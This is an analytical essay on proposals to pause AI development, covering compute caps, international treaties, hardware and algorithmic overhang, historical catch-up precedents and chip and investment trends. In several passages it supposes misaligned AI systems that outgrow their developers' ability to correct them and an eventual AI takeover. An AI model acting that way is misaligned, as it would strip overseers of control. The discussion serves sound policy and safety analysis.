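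That last measure directly addresses hardware overhang. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began. Each side might have a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or these might be built in a third country, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. For example, the US could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Chips from before the agreement would survive, as would everything researchers had learned and published, so algorithmic overhang is the larger gap in the plan.

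Plan A deals with displacement by giving everyone the same knowledge, so that no company has a secret lead to lose. Anyone who wants a careful developer to stay ahead would object to this. Instead of a single global regulator, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check the results. Public research would make favours to a company easier to notice, but companies could still capture their national regulators.

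The cap on computing power for research is the least ambitious design and the closest to something governments could adopt soon. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they help to improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. From January 2027, capabilities research could use no more than 15% of a company's computing power, compared with 64% in their example of a company without a cap.

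They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put Plan A or the MIRI treaty in place.

The cap would reduce the risk that one company it covered would displace another, because each could see from audited figures that the others were complying. It would not bind China, but the AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

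The cap's main weakness is overhang because, as with other input limits, chips are left free for research once it ends. It also limits the share of computing power used for research rather than the amount, so a company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing power could still do as much as before by slightly more than quadrupling its total.

Regulatory capture could weaken the definition of capabilities research more easily than the 15% figure. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, including safety work with that side effect, and admit that there are many edge cases. To avoid this problem, the group's August proposal would have companies reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety and publish the code and outputs from it, with few exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving the results to its competitors.

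### Adoption and state power

Opponents can reply that the changes that make a pause safer also make it less likely. One company can stop by itself, but a cap on every American developer would probably need an act of Congress, and the MIRI treaty would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. By mid-September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

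A wider pause also needs more state power. The technology newsletter Stratechery argued that it would be better to "roll the dice" than to accept a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence, because living freely matters as well as surviving (quoted in Reece, 2026). On the panel with Hendrycks, the entrepreneur Max Hodak predicted that enforcing a training ban would take a surveillance state.

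Carlsmith supports restraint but shares part of this worry, particularly about how development would resume after an international pause. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without building any AI itself, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft. Rival countries have no equally neutral inspector. The US would have to show its most sensitive methods to a body whose staff might include people working for China. Governments could instead share their secrets freely, merge their projects or let the strongest country enforce the rules on everyone else, but the last two options would concentrate power. A treaty that only forbids development avoids the inspection problem but provides no way to decide when the ban should end.

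These objections are partly new. Overhang, less careful rivals and regulatory capture were reasons to expect an attempted pause to fail or do harm. The new concern is that governments may never adopt a pause, which would leave the risk unchanged.

In the earlier figures, the risk was 30% with no pause, 15% with a pause that works and 40% with one that fails. Suppose campaigning for a treaty has a 5% chance of producing a pause that works, a 5% chance of producing one that fails and a 90% chance of producing nothing. The overall risk falls from 30% to 29.75%. If the chance of a failed pause is 10% instead, the risk rises to 30.25%. The campaign lowers the risk as long as a failed pause is less than one and a half times as likely as a working one, however small both chances are. This means that a pause, if one happens, must have more than a 40% chance of working, which is the same break-even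 point as before.

A low chance that a pause will be adopted is a reason to spend effort elsewhere, but it is not by itself a reason to oppose people who try to get one. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the overall probability of success from how much good additional effort would do, and says the second is what matters.

Doubts about feasibility are a reason to oppose a pause only when combined with the original premises. A campaign for a treaty might produce a law that binds only American companies, or a treaty that collapses after a decade of chip production. Karnofsky's fear of a partial pause is an argument of this kind. A better draft treaty does not fully answer it, because campaigners do not control what legislatures pass. But opponents who argue this way have to say which bad version they expect and why it is more likely than a good one.

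The objection to state power is a separate premise, and it applies most strongly when a pause succeeds. It raises the 15% in the calculation if permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe. If enforcement added a five-point chance of tyranny, the campaign would be justified only if the pause were more likely to work than to fail. If it added 15 points, even a pause that was certain to work would not reduce the overall risk of catastrophe. Stratechery goes further and accepts a greater chance of death in exchange for freedom. People who hold that view have more reason to oppose an effective pause than an ineffective one, whereas the original complaint was that pauses fail.

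How much state power a pause requires depends largely on how long it has to last. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips alone. A pause lasting decades would also have to restrict algorithmic research, and the surveillance needed to be sure of compliance frightens him much more. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research. A short pause that covers many countries but restricts only chips therefore avoids much of the objection to state power. But it is more exposed to overhang, because researchers would keep improving their methods during the pause and could use them at full scale when it ended.

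## How a pause could lead to a faster jump later

Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years and restrict nothing else. Manufacturers keep making better chips, companies keep buying them to serve customers, and researchers keep testing new training methods on small models. When the restriction ends, a developer can apply two years of improvements in chips and methods to a single training run. Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in several smaller steps.

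The overhang argument is that a pause could lead to a faster jump in AI capabilities later. The size of the jump depends on what keeps improving during the pause, and the harm depends on how much people would have learned from the intermediate steps that the jump skips.

### What builds up during a pause

Hardware overhang builds up during a pause as chips get cheaper and more numerous, so a developer can afford a larger training run than before. Algorithmic overhang comes from better methods that researchers have found but not yet used at full scale. Once a model is trained, developers can also use a large stock of chips to run many copies of it.

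Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about eight, according to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished, and the chips companies had bought to serve customers could run many more. *Data Insights*, a chart collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. Two years at that rate would multiply capacity by 21, even if nobody trained a new model. Since the extra copies could do AI research, a pause that didn't restrict chips might make a later intelligence explosion faster.

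Belrose also expects existing models to get stronger during a pause. Language models do better when they can try several ideas and check their own work, and better hardware makes this cheaper.

Algorithmic overhang builds up only if researchers can find better methods without large training runs. The best evidence that they can is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett, the critic of indefinite pauses). Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original experiments had used. By his estimate, researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip.

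That figure probably understates the computing that research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. New methods also require more computing over time. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap could then slow research noticeably.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Overhang began as a worry that AI software would lag behind hardware. In *Hard takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, wrote that computing power had far outpaced anyone's understanding of how to make computers think, so getting AI right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He noted that the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

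*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) argues that human-level AI should bring gradual change if it arrives early and sudden change if it arrives late. Sandberg summarised the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If computing power is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If software is the main obstacle, AI will arrive later, after hardware has improved further, and its makers can run many copies, or very fast ones, straight away.

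In this version, the delay comes from the difficulty of the software, not from a pause. Sandberg suggested remedies including working harder on the software and deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to slow chips. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* still uses the term in the older sense, for a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. The pause debate is more concerned with how much larger the next training runs could be.

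OpenAI used the argument in 2023 to support building artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. AGI means AI systems generally smarter than humans. In its statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which the first AGI leads to much more powerful successors. Altman expected a slower takeoff if AGI came early because there would be less of a compute overhang. He also wrote that short timelines seemed to make coordination easier.

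The fullest defence of that view is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by two writers outside OpenAI who were not wholly persuaded. They concede that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that the world is unlikely to get both, because chips will accumulate and more companies will join the race in the meantime.

OpenAI's statement did not rule out slowing down. It also said that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. (Altman later sought money for chip factories, which would increase any overhang, but that bears on Altman's sincerity rather than on the argument.)

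### Why a jump could be worse than steady progress

Belrose objected to a jump because people make complicated technology safe by trying it, finding what goes wrong and correcting it. If each new AI is only modestly more powerful than the last, researchers can study its faults while they are still manageable, and use the previous, well-tested generation to help check the new one. After a large jump, the tested systems may be too weak to help, and the new one may be too capable for people to correct. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such sudden jumps.

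Governments and the public, too, usually respond to a technology after seeing what it does, so a jump leaves them less time between the first clear warning and a system that could cause a catastrophe.

This argument assumes that lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If the most dangerous faults appear only in systems that can already overpower their developers, practice on weaker systems may teach researchers little about those faults. Researchers would then lose less if a jump skipped the weaker systems, but they would also gain less from a pause, because they would spend it studying weak models.

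### A two-year pause in numbers

Researchers measure a jump by the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computing power, a developer that adopts it and keeps using the original amount triples its effective compute.

Suppose that each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better methods triple efficiency. If a developer spends the same on its first training run after a two-year pause as it did on its last run before the pause, effective computing power jumps by a factor of (1.4 × 3)², or about 18. If methods also stop improving during the pause, the factor is 1.4², or about 2. If chips stop improving as well, there is no jump.

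Without a pause, spending would have grown too. If it had grown 2.5 times a year, effective compute would have grown by (1.4 × 3 × 2.5)², or about 110 times. Even after the jump, the pause therefore leaves the developer with about a sixth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had.

Current estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold each year, and the computing power used to train leading language models grows 5-fold. Most of the growth in computing power comes from spending, which grows 3.5-fold each year.

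The rate at which methods improve is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3- to 4-fold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for models catching up to a level that others have already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That estimate includes gains from better training data and from training done after a model's initial run.

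| Yearly growth | Jump if only large runs stop | Jump if methods stop improving too | Two years without a pause | Normal progress contained in the first jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.4×, methods 3×, spending 2.5× | 18× | 2× | 110× | 15 months |
| Chips 1.49×, methods 2×, training compute 5× | 9× | 2.2× | 100× | 11 months |
| Chips 1.49×, methods 10×, training compute 5× | 220× | 2.2× | 2,500× | 17 months |
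| Chips 1.49×, methods 50×, training compute 5× | 5,600× | 2.2× | 62,500× | 19 months |

The last column shows how long the jump's gain in effective compute would normally take. This time varies much less than the size of the jump, because when methods improve faster, normal progress is faster too. At the 10-fold rate, a two-year pause ends in a jump equal to about 17 months of normal progress, which leaves AI about seven months behind where it would have been. This assumes that developers can use the whole backlog at once.

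These calculations also assume that the budget for a training run stays fixed during the pause, so they may understate the jump. The *Data Insights* collection estimates that total computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. If that continued, a developer with a constant share of the world's chips would have almost seven times as much computing power after two years. If methods also improved 10-fold a year, its jump would be about 680-fold instead of 220-fold.

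On the other hand, some of the measured progress in methods may depend on larger training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes methods that help at every scale from those whose benefits grow with computing power, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, reports that an earlier study found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but that less than 100-fold of it appears in small training runs. The gain in small runs works out to at most about 1.5 times a year. If methods improved only that fast during a pause, the two-year jump would be about 5 times.

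A discovery could still make the later jump much larger. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing. If someone found a comparable improvement during a pause and could test it only on small models, its full effect would come as a surprise when large runs resumed.

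### The conditions for a jump

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, argues that a pause causes a jump only if two conditions hold. The restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to largely catch up with where they would have been without it. They can catch up only if chips and methods have kept improving and skipping the intermediate models has set them back little.

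A restriction could end suddenly if, for example, it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it after a rival's breakthrough. To avoid this, legislators could raise the limit in steps. In the simple case above, spreading the 18-fold backlog over three years would make effective compute grow about 27 times a year instead of 10.5. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is roughly 40% faster than normal. This is still a risk, but a very different one from an 18-fold jump overnight. Belrose accepts that a gradual end would help but doubts that governments would manage one.

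The second condition, that chips and methods keep improving, partly conflicts with an effective pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 blog post, points out that halting large training runs would reduce demand for everything they require, from chip factories to new researchers. Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress speeds up further progress, because new models bring in revenue, attract investors and help with research. If a pause cut the yearly gain from chips to 1.2 times and the yearly gain from methods from 10 times to 3 times, the two-year jump would fall from about 220 times to 13 times. The fall would probably be smaller today than in 2023, because companies now have large businesses serving existing models and would keep buying chips to run them.

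Developers learn to do very large training runs by doing slightly smaller ones, so the experience they miss during a pause matters. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. The weaker the 2018 model would have been, the more progress depends on something other than computing power. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between full catch-up after a pause and progress that simply resumes at its old rate, but doesn't claim to know where. Historical cases and measured growth rates provide some evidence.

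This condition also affects the argument about less careful rivals. A company that stops alone and can catch up quickly will probably lose its lead only for a while. If it cannot catch up, it may lose the lead for good, but there will be no large jump when it resumes. So an opponent of a unilateral stop should not give full weight to both a large jump and a permanent loss of the lead.

### Less helpful than it seems, or harmful

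People who mention overhang often leave it unclear whether they think a pause would help less than its supporters expect or would be worse than no pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates these claims, and the difference affects the break-even calculation. If overhang means that a successful pause lowers the risk from 30% to 20% rather than to 15%, the pause is less useful but still worth having. Overhang makes even a successful pause harmful only if the risk ends up above 30%.

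That happens only if time with more advanced models is much more valuable for safety research than time with today's, and developers use up the backlog so fast that researchers lose more than they gained during the pause. In the 10-fold case, researchers gain 24 months with today's models and lose about 17 months with steadily improving ones. After the jump, AI progresses as it would have without the pause, but about seven months later.

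If a month with the better models is worth twice as much as a month with today's, the researchers lose the equivalent of about 33 months and gain 24, so the pause does net harm. The pause would break even if a month with the better models were worth about 1.4 times as much. If the pause also stops methods from improving, the jump contains only about two and a half months of normal progress, and the break-even ratio rises to almost 10.

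Many people who make the overhang argument think that time close to dangerous AI is worth several times as much as time now. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* put the ratio at ten. Nobody has measured it, and it may differ between kinds of work. Negotiating a treaty, for example, takes time no matter which models exist.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* says we should presume that overhang, as a side effect of a pause, is smaller than the delay itself. That presumption looks weak if only large runs stop and methods keep improving 10-fold a year, because the later jump then cancels more than two-thirds of the delay. The post argues more convincingly that developers would need time to use up the backlog, since they would have to build new systems, find faults in them and train people, and many of these jobs have to happen in sequence.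 If the final approach to superintelligence would have taken only about two years without a pause, researchers would lose much time only if developers worked through the backlog within months.

### Whether scaling up now slows progress later

If unused capacity makes a later jump possible, developers might make AI safer by using that capacity now. In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) argues that this works only if dangerous AI is still some way off. Training runs now grow partly because companies spend more on them each year. The leading company will eventually reach the most it can or will spend, and its training runs then can't grow much faster than chips improve.

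Scaling up early makes takeoff slower if dangerous AI arrives after spending has reached its limit, because developers can then no longer speed up progress by spending more. But if dangerous AI arrives while spending is still rising, building larger models now mainly makes it arrive sooner, and developers will still be able to speed up progress when it does. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* made the same objection to OpenAI's statement, arguing that if AGI came within a few years, companies would still be able to spend far more, which is itself a large overhang.

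Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, quadrupling every year. If the most one company could spend were $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would reach that limit in a little over two years at that rate. Scaling up faster now has almost no benefit of this kind for someone who expects superintelligence before then, which Christiano thinks is quite possible. Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion in the next three years is unlikely, so he has more reason to value faster scaling.

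The benefit may be modest even after spending stops growing. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and methods by a factor of 10, effective compute would still grow about 15-fold a year, compared with 50-fold now. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, progress would slow by only about 30%.

Gloor also argues that slowing AI too late would be worse than slowing it too early, because governments may get no second chance. If they act too early, they may waste some effort but still be able to correct their policy. This is a good reason to prefer acting early if an early restriction can be kept up or repeated, but a weaker one for people like Patel, who expect governments to have only one opportunity to pause.

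In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht gives a different reason to think there is little overhang today. So far, new methods have arrived at about the time the available chips could run them, and developers who want to go further have to wait for more hardware. Even a company with unlimited money would have to wait, because the largest data centres take about two years to build. Higher spending therefore increases capability slowly, which gives people some time to react. If training paused but construction continued, this delay would disappear, because the data centres would already be built when the pause ended.

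## Whether capabilities would catch up after a pause

In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had advanced suddenly after a pause. He went through a database of 135 technologies, most with figures for cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technical records. Altogether he examined several hundred graphs and found no good example.

Heninger looked for catch-up growth, which is faster-than-normal progress that returns a technology to its earlier trend after a pause. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause and better inputs drove the faster progress afterwards. Chips are the most important input for AI.

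### The nearest precedents

The closest match is the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record rose extremely fast for the next two years.

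This is roughly what the overhang argument predicts, although the record did not quite return to its pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Heninger points out that few people had much at stake, since even the most expensive record-breaking cars have cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier, which would have made the gains more gradual. AI companies have far more at stake, but during a pause the law would stop them from using better chips early.

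Optical fibre's capacity grew steadily, stalled and then grew rapidly back to its trend, which looks even more like an overhang on a graph. But the stall came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable needed one big change, while the fourth needed three changes to work together, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists got all they could from one design and moved to the next. Heninger excludes both cases because nobody was holding the technology back. Both are still weak evidence that a stalled technology can return to its trend if people keep working on it during the stall.

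Prohibition seems a better test, because the US banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while American industry became more productive and other countries kept distilling and brewing. Heninger could not find production costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but this is weak evidence about costs because Prohibition ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

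Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules tightened and costs rose. If repealing the rules today would return costs to the old trend, new reactors would become about a million times cheaper. Even advocates of repeal hope only for a factor of ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trend covers just four years and Heninger doubts that it would have lasted. One of his readers thought that nuclear power does have an overhang of better reactor designs, but that the industry would have to rebuild its workforce and factories before it could use them. A long pause could leave the AI industry in a similar position.

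Another reader suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. Treaties had nearly stopped battleship construction, while aircraft kept improving. By the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the US carrier force then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies and found what seemed to be an overhang in the US and perhaps Italy, but in no other great power. A naval blogger then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, and in places off by a factor of ten. The blogger also argued that the US built so many carriers because it was at war. If so, the main lesson for AI is that governments that abandon a pause because of a crisis could raise AI spending at the same time, which would add to any overhang.

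### How much the search proves

Heninger found no good example of catch-up growth in several hundred graphs, but most of them could not test whether it follows a pause. A test requires a technology that someone stopped from outside and later released, and he describes only a handful. His search shows that catch-up growth is uncommon, but it is weaker evidence about how often it happens after a real pause.

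Heninger's explanations for the missing examples may be more useful than the count. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists agreed to stop all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the next year under strict guidelines, and regulation is still tighter than before the ban. Matthew Barnett makes a similar point in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, citing the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. Governments may never lift those bans, in which case there would be no jump.

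This is reassuring for a pause of a few years but less so for a longer one. Heninger cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff, which found that only about 40% of the policies American voters narrowly approved in state referendums were still in force after a few decades. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a limit on computing power could also stop working without a repeal, because better methods would eventually let developers train dangerous models on chips that no government monitors.

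Some of Heninger's readers objected that AI is different because computing power is its main bottleneck. One pointed out that when better hardware arrived in the past, AI researchers quickly beat earlier results by trying methods that had needed too much computing power before. Land speed records support this objection. They were the only case in Heninger's search where progress jumped after a pause with an outside cause, and they also depended most obviously on a single input, the car's engine.

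However, chip makers need AI companies as customers in a way that makers of jet engines did not need racing drivers, so a pause could slow progress in chips as well. If computing power is the main bottleneck, a halt to large training runs may also slow the discovery of better methods. Such a bottleneck would therefore strengthen the case for hardware overhang but weaken the case for algorithmic overhang.

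### How fast chips and methods improve

Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates the yearly improvement at 49%, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. After two years, the same budget would buy a training run 12% larger at the slower rate, or four times as large at the faster rate. The hardware part of the jump therefore depends on whether a new generation of chips arrives during the pause.

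The number of chips is growing too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Estimates of how fast methods improve differ much more, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress* (2025), which supplies one of the three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* measures how fast the price of a given benchmark result falls, then removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. But the total cost of running the benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, because the best results need larger models that do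 more reasoning.

Repeating an old result quickly gets cheaper, while achieving a new one remains expensive. After a pause, developers would be trying to reach a level nobody had reached before. The highest estimates come from models catching up with existing ones, so they probably overstate how far better methods would take developers.

### Whether better methods need large experiments

All these rates come from years in which the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing power, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in methods. They tested many of the small changes researchers have made to language models since 2017 and found that together these increased training efficiency less than tenfold.

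Two other changes made up 88% of the progress that could be explained between 2012 and 2023, measured in orders of magnitude: the switch to the transformer and a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Both help more at larger scales, so developers would have gained much less from them if training runs had stopped growing.

A limit on training runs may also make such discoveries harder, because some better methods might look worse than the old ones in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on computing power, including legal ones, could slow progress in methods substantially. But their experiments used very small models, and they extrapolated the results to runs about a million times larger. They also left out progress since 2023, including most of the work on models that reason before answering.

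Peter Barnett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the 36 innovations described earlier. He argues that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. A cap set at the computing power used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed the same number of innovations as the eight-H100 limit.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts innovations and Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one helped. Most innovations help only a little, so researchers could make half the innovations on a list during a pause and still miss most of the gain, or they could happen to find the one that matters most. Since progress depends heavily on rare discoveries, an average yearly rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular two-year pause.

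Restrictions on China's access to chips provide some real-world evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier that was built under these limits, as a sign that good methods can partly replace hardware. But DeepSeek was working while American companies trained larger models and showed what was possible. In a worldwide pause, developers would have no larger new models to learn from.

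AI systems could also do more of the research. Whether that would help depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity near zero means extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its basic model that researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power. When the model accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need, the elasticity falls to about zero. Both estimates rest on limited data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats computing power for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data.

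### A smaller jump

The calculation in the previous section assumed that methods would improve at full speed during the pause. Suppose instead that they improve at a fraction *r* of their normal speed. If chips improve by a factor *c* a year and methods normally improve by a factor *m*, the jump after *T* years is

*c*^*T* × *m*^(*rT*)

If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, the combined gain over a two-year pause would be 1.4² × 3², or about 18-fold. If methods advanced at half speed during the pause, the gain would be 1.4² × 3, or about 6-fold.

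The table repeats this with Epoch AI's figures, in which chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods 10-fold. The 12% row assumes that researchers keep only the kind of progress that does not depend on scale, using the share that Gundlach and colleagues found. The last column shows how valuable a month of safety research with the better models would have to be, compared with a month with today's, for the pause to do net harm.

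| Speed of methods during the pause | Jump, methods normally 3× | Jump, methods normally 10× | Normal progress in the 10× jump | Value at which the pause does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18× | 220× | 17 months | 1.4× |
| 50% | 6× | 22× | 9.5 months | 2.5× |
| 12% | 2.5× | 4× | 4 months | 6× |
| 0% | 2× | 2.2× | 2.5 months | 10× |

At half speed, a two-year pause would delay AI by more than a year even after the jump. Someone could still oppose the pause because of overhang, but they would have to claim that a month with the better models is worth at least two and a half months with today's models.

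The value of *r* also depends on what the pause restricts. If the law limits only the size of each training run, companies can use all their research chips for thousands of smaller experiments, and methods might improve almost as fast as they would without a pause. A cap on all computing power for research, such as the one Larsen and Dean propose, would slow that improvement more.

### Whether chip production would continue

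A fall in demand from AI companies would hurt chip makers far more now than it would have in 2023. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from less than $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars.

But chip sales would have to fall a long way to prevent an overhang. Sales have grown so quickly that all the AI chips in the world amount to only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales stayed flat for two years, the total stock of computing power would nearly triple, leaving aside old chips that wear out. And because each dollar buys more computing power every year, the amount sold could stay flat even if spending fell by more than half.

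How far demand for chips would fall depends on the customers who use existing models. Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. If it moved all of that to serving customers, it could serve nearly three times as many without buying more chips. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If customers' demand grew at that rate, the company would use up the spare capacity in about a year and then need to buy chips again. Nobody knows whether demand would keep growing without better models.

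Some of the additional computing capacity is already under construction. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. If a two-year pause began now and Meta finished the site, the largest data centre would have more than twice as much capacity when the pause ended.

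### Whether investment would return

A pause may reduce investment in AI more easily than it reduces the supply of chips. Heninger argued that new technologies depend on hype because investors pay for future success rather than present profits. Even a temporary ban gives them reason to think that success may never come. Venture capital could return quickly when the ban ended, but people who had chosen other careers would take longer to return.

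The same worry leads wolajacy to warn that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. The blogger argues that investment would be hard to restart because it depends on momentum, interest on debt and the mood of the market. As evidence that investors are easily frightened, wolajacy cites their reaction to a recent crisis involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which the blogger considers a relatively narrow problem.

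An AI slowdown does not have to end a boom, especially when companies can keep earning money from their existing models. Stock markets do depend heavily on AI. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reported in September that optimism about AI had been the main cause of rising share prices over the past year. By 9 November a sell-off had removed $3 trillion from US stocks. But IBTimes UK's *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* (2026) reports that Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, thought infrastructure shortages could strengthen the industry by making companies spend more carefully. She was not talking about a legal ban, which investors might fear more.

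An AI winter would reduce the number of chips that build up during a pause and leave nobody willing to pay for a large training run afterwards, so the same pause cannot bring both a winter and a large jump. With the earlier figures, a developer whose training budget has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would get a 1.8-fold jump instead of an 18-fold one. If the budget has fallen to less than an eighteenth, there would be no jump.

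wolajacy's account of AI progress leaves little room for overhang in any case. If only cheaper computing and more investment drive progress, researchers have no large stock of better methods to build up. A two-year pause would then add a factor of about two from better chips, even if investors stayed.

The two dangers may apply to pauses of different lengths. Investors would probably wait out a six-month pause with a fixed end date, but such a pause would leave a smaller backlog of chips and methods. An open-ended pause that lasted ten years would give investors more reason to leave. The risk of a jump in capabilities may therefore be greatest after a pause of intermediate length, long enough for a large backlog to build up but short enough that investors stay.

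Anyone who accepts wolajacy's argument must also explain why the winter would last. Grace thinks people who fear a lasting winter trust today's society too much and later ones too little, since later societies could decide for themselves to restart AI development. Computing would also get cheaper during the winter, so building a powerful AI would cost less and depend less on investors' enthusiasm.

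### Whether avoiding a jump is worth the race

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, think the argument fails even if a pause would lead to a jump in capabilities. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* they call it suicidal to race ahead to use up spare hardware, because researchers are too far from knowing how to align AI. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. In their view, nobody is close to knowing how to make such a system reliably care about what its makers want, and growing more of them sooner does not solve the problem.

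Their reply depends on how far away a solution is. If researchers need 30 more years and dangerous AI is three years away, smooth progress only gives them three years of practice on gradually improving models before a catastrophe, so it hardly matters if a pause makes progress less smooth. A two-year pause would not help much either, which is why MIRI wants a halt that lasts until the problem is solved. If researchers need only three or four years, as some opponents of a pause believe, both the extra time and the quality of the models they study matter a great deal.

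Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can avoid a sudden change by using all the available hardware. Human intelligence developed gradually from that of earlier apes, yet it changed the world too quickly for other animals to adapt. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might soon discover better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster AIs could follow. AI could become much more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

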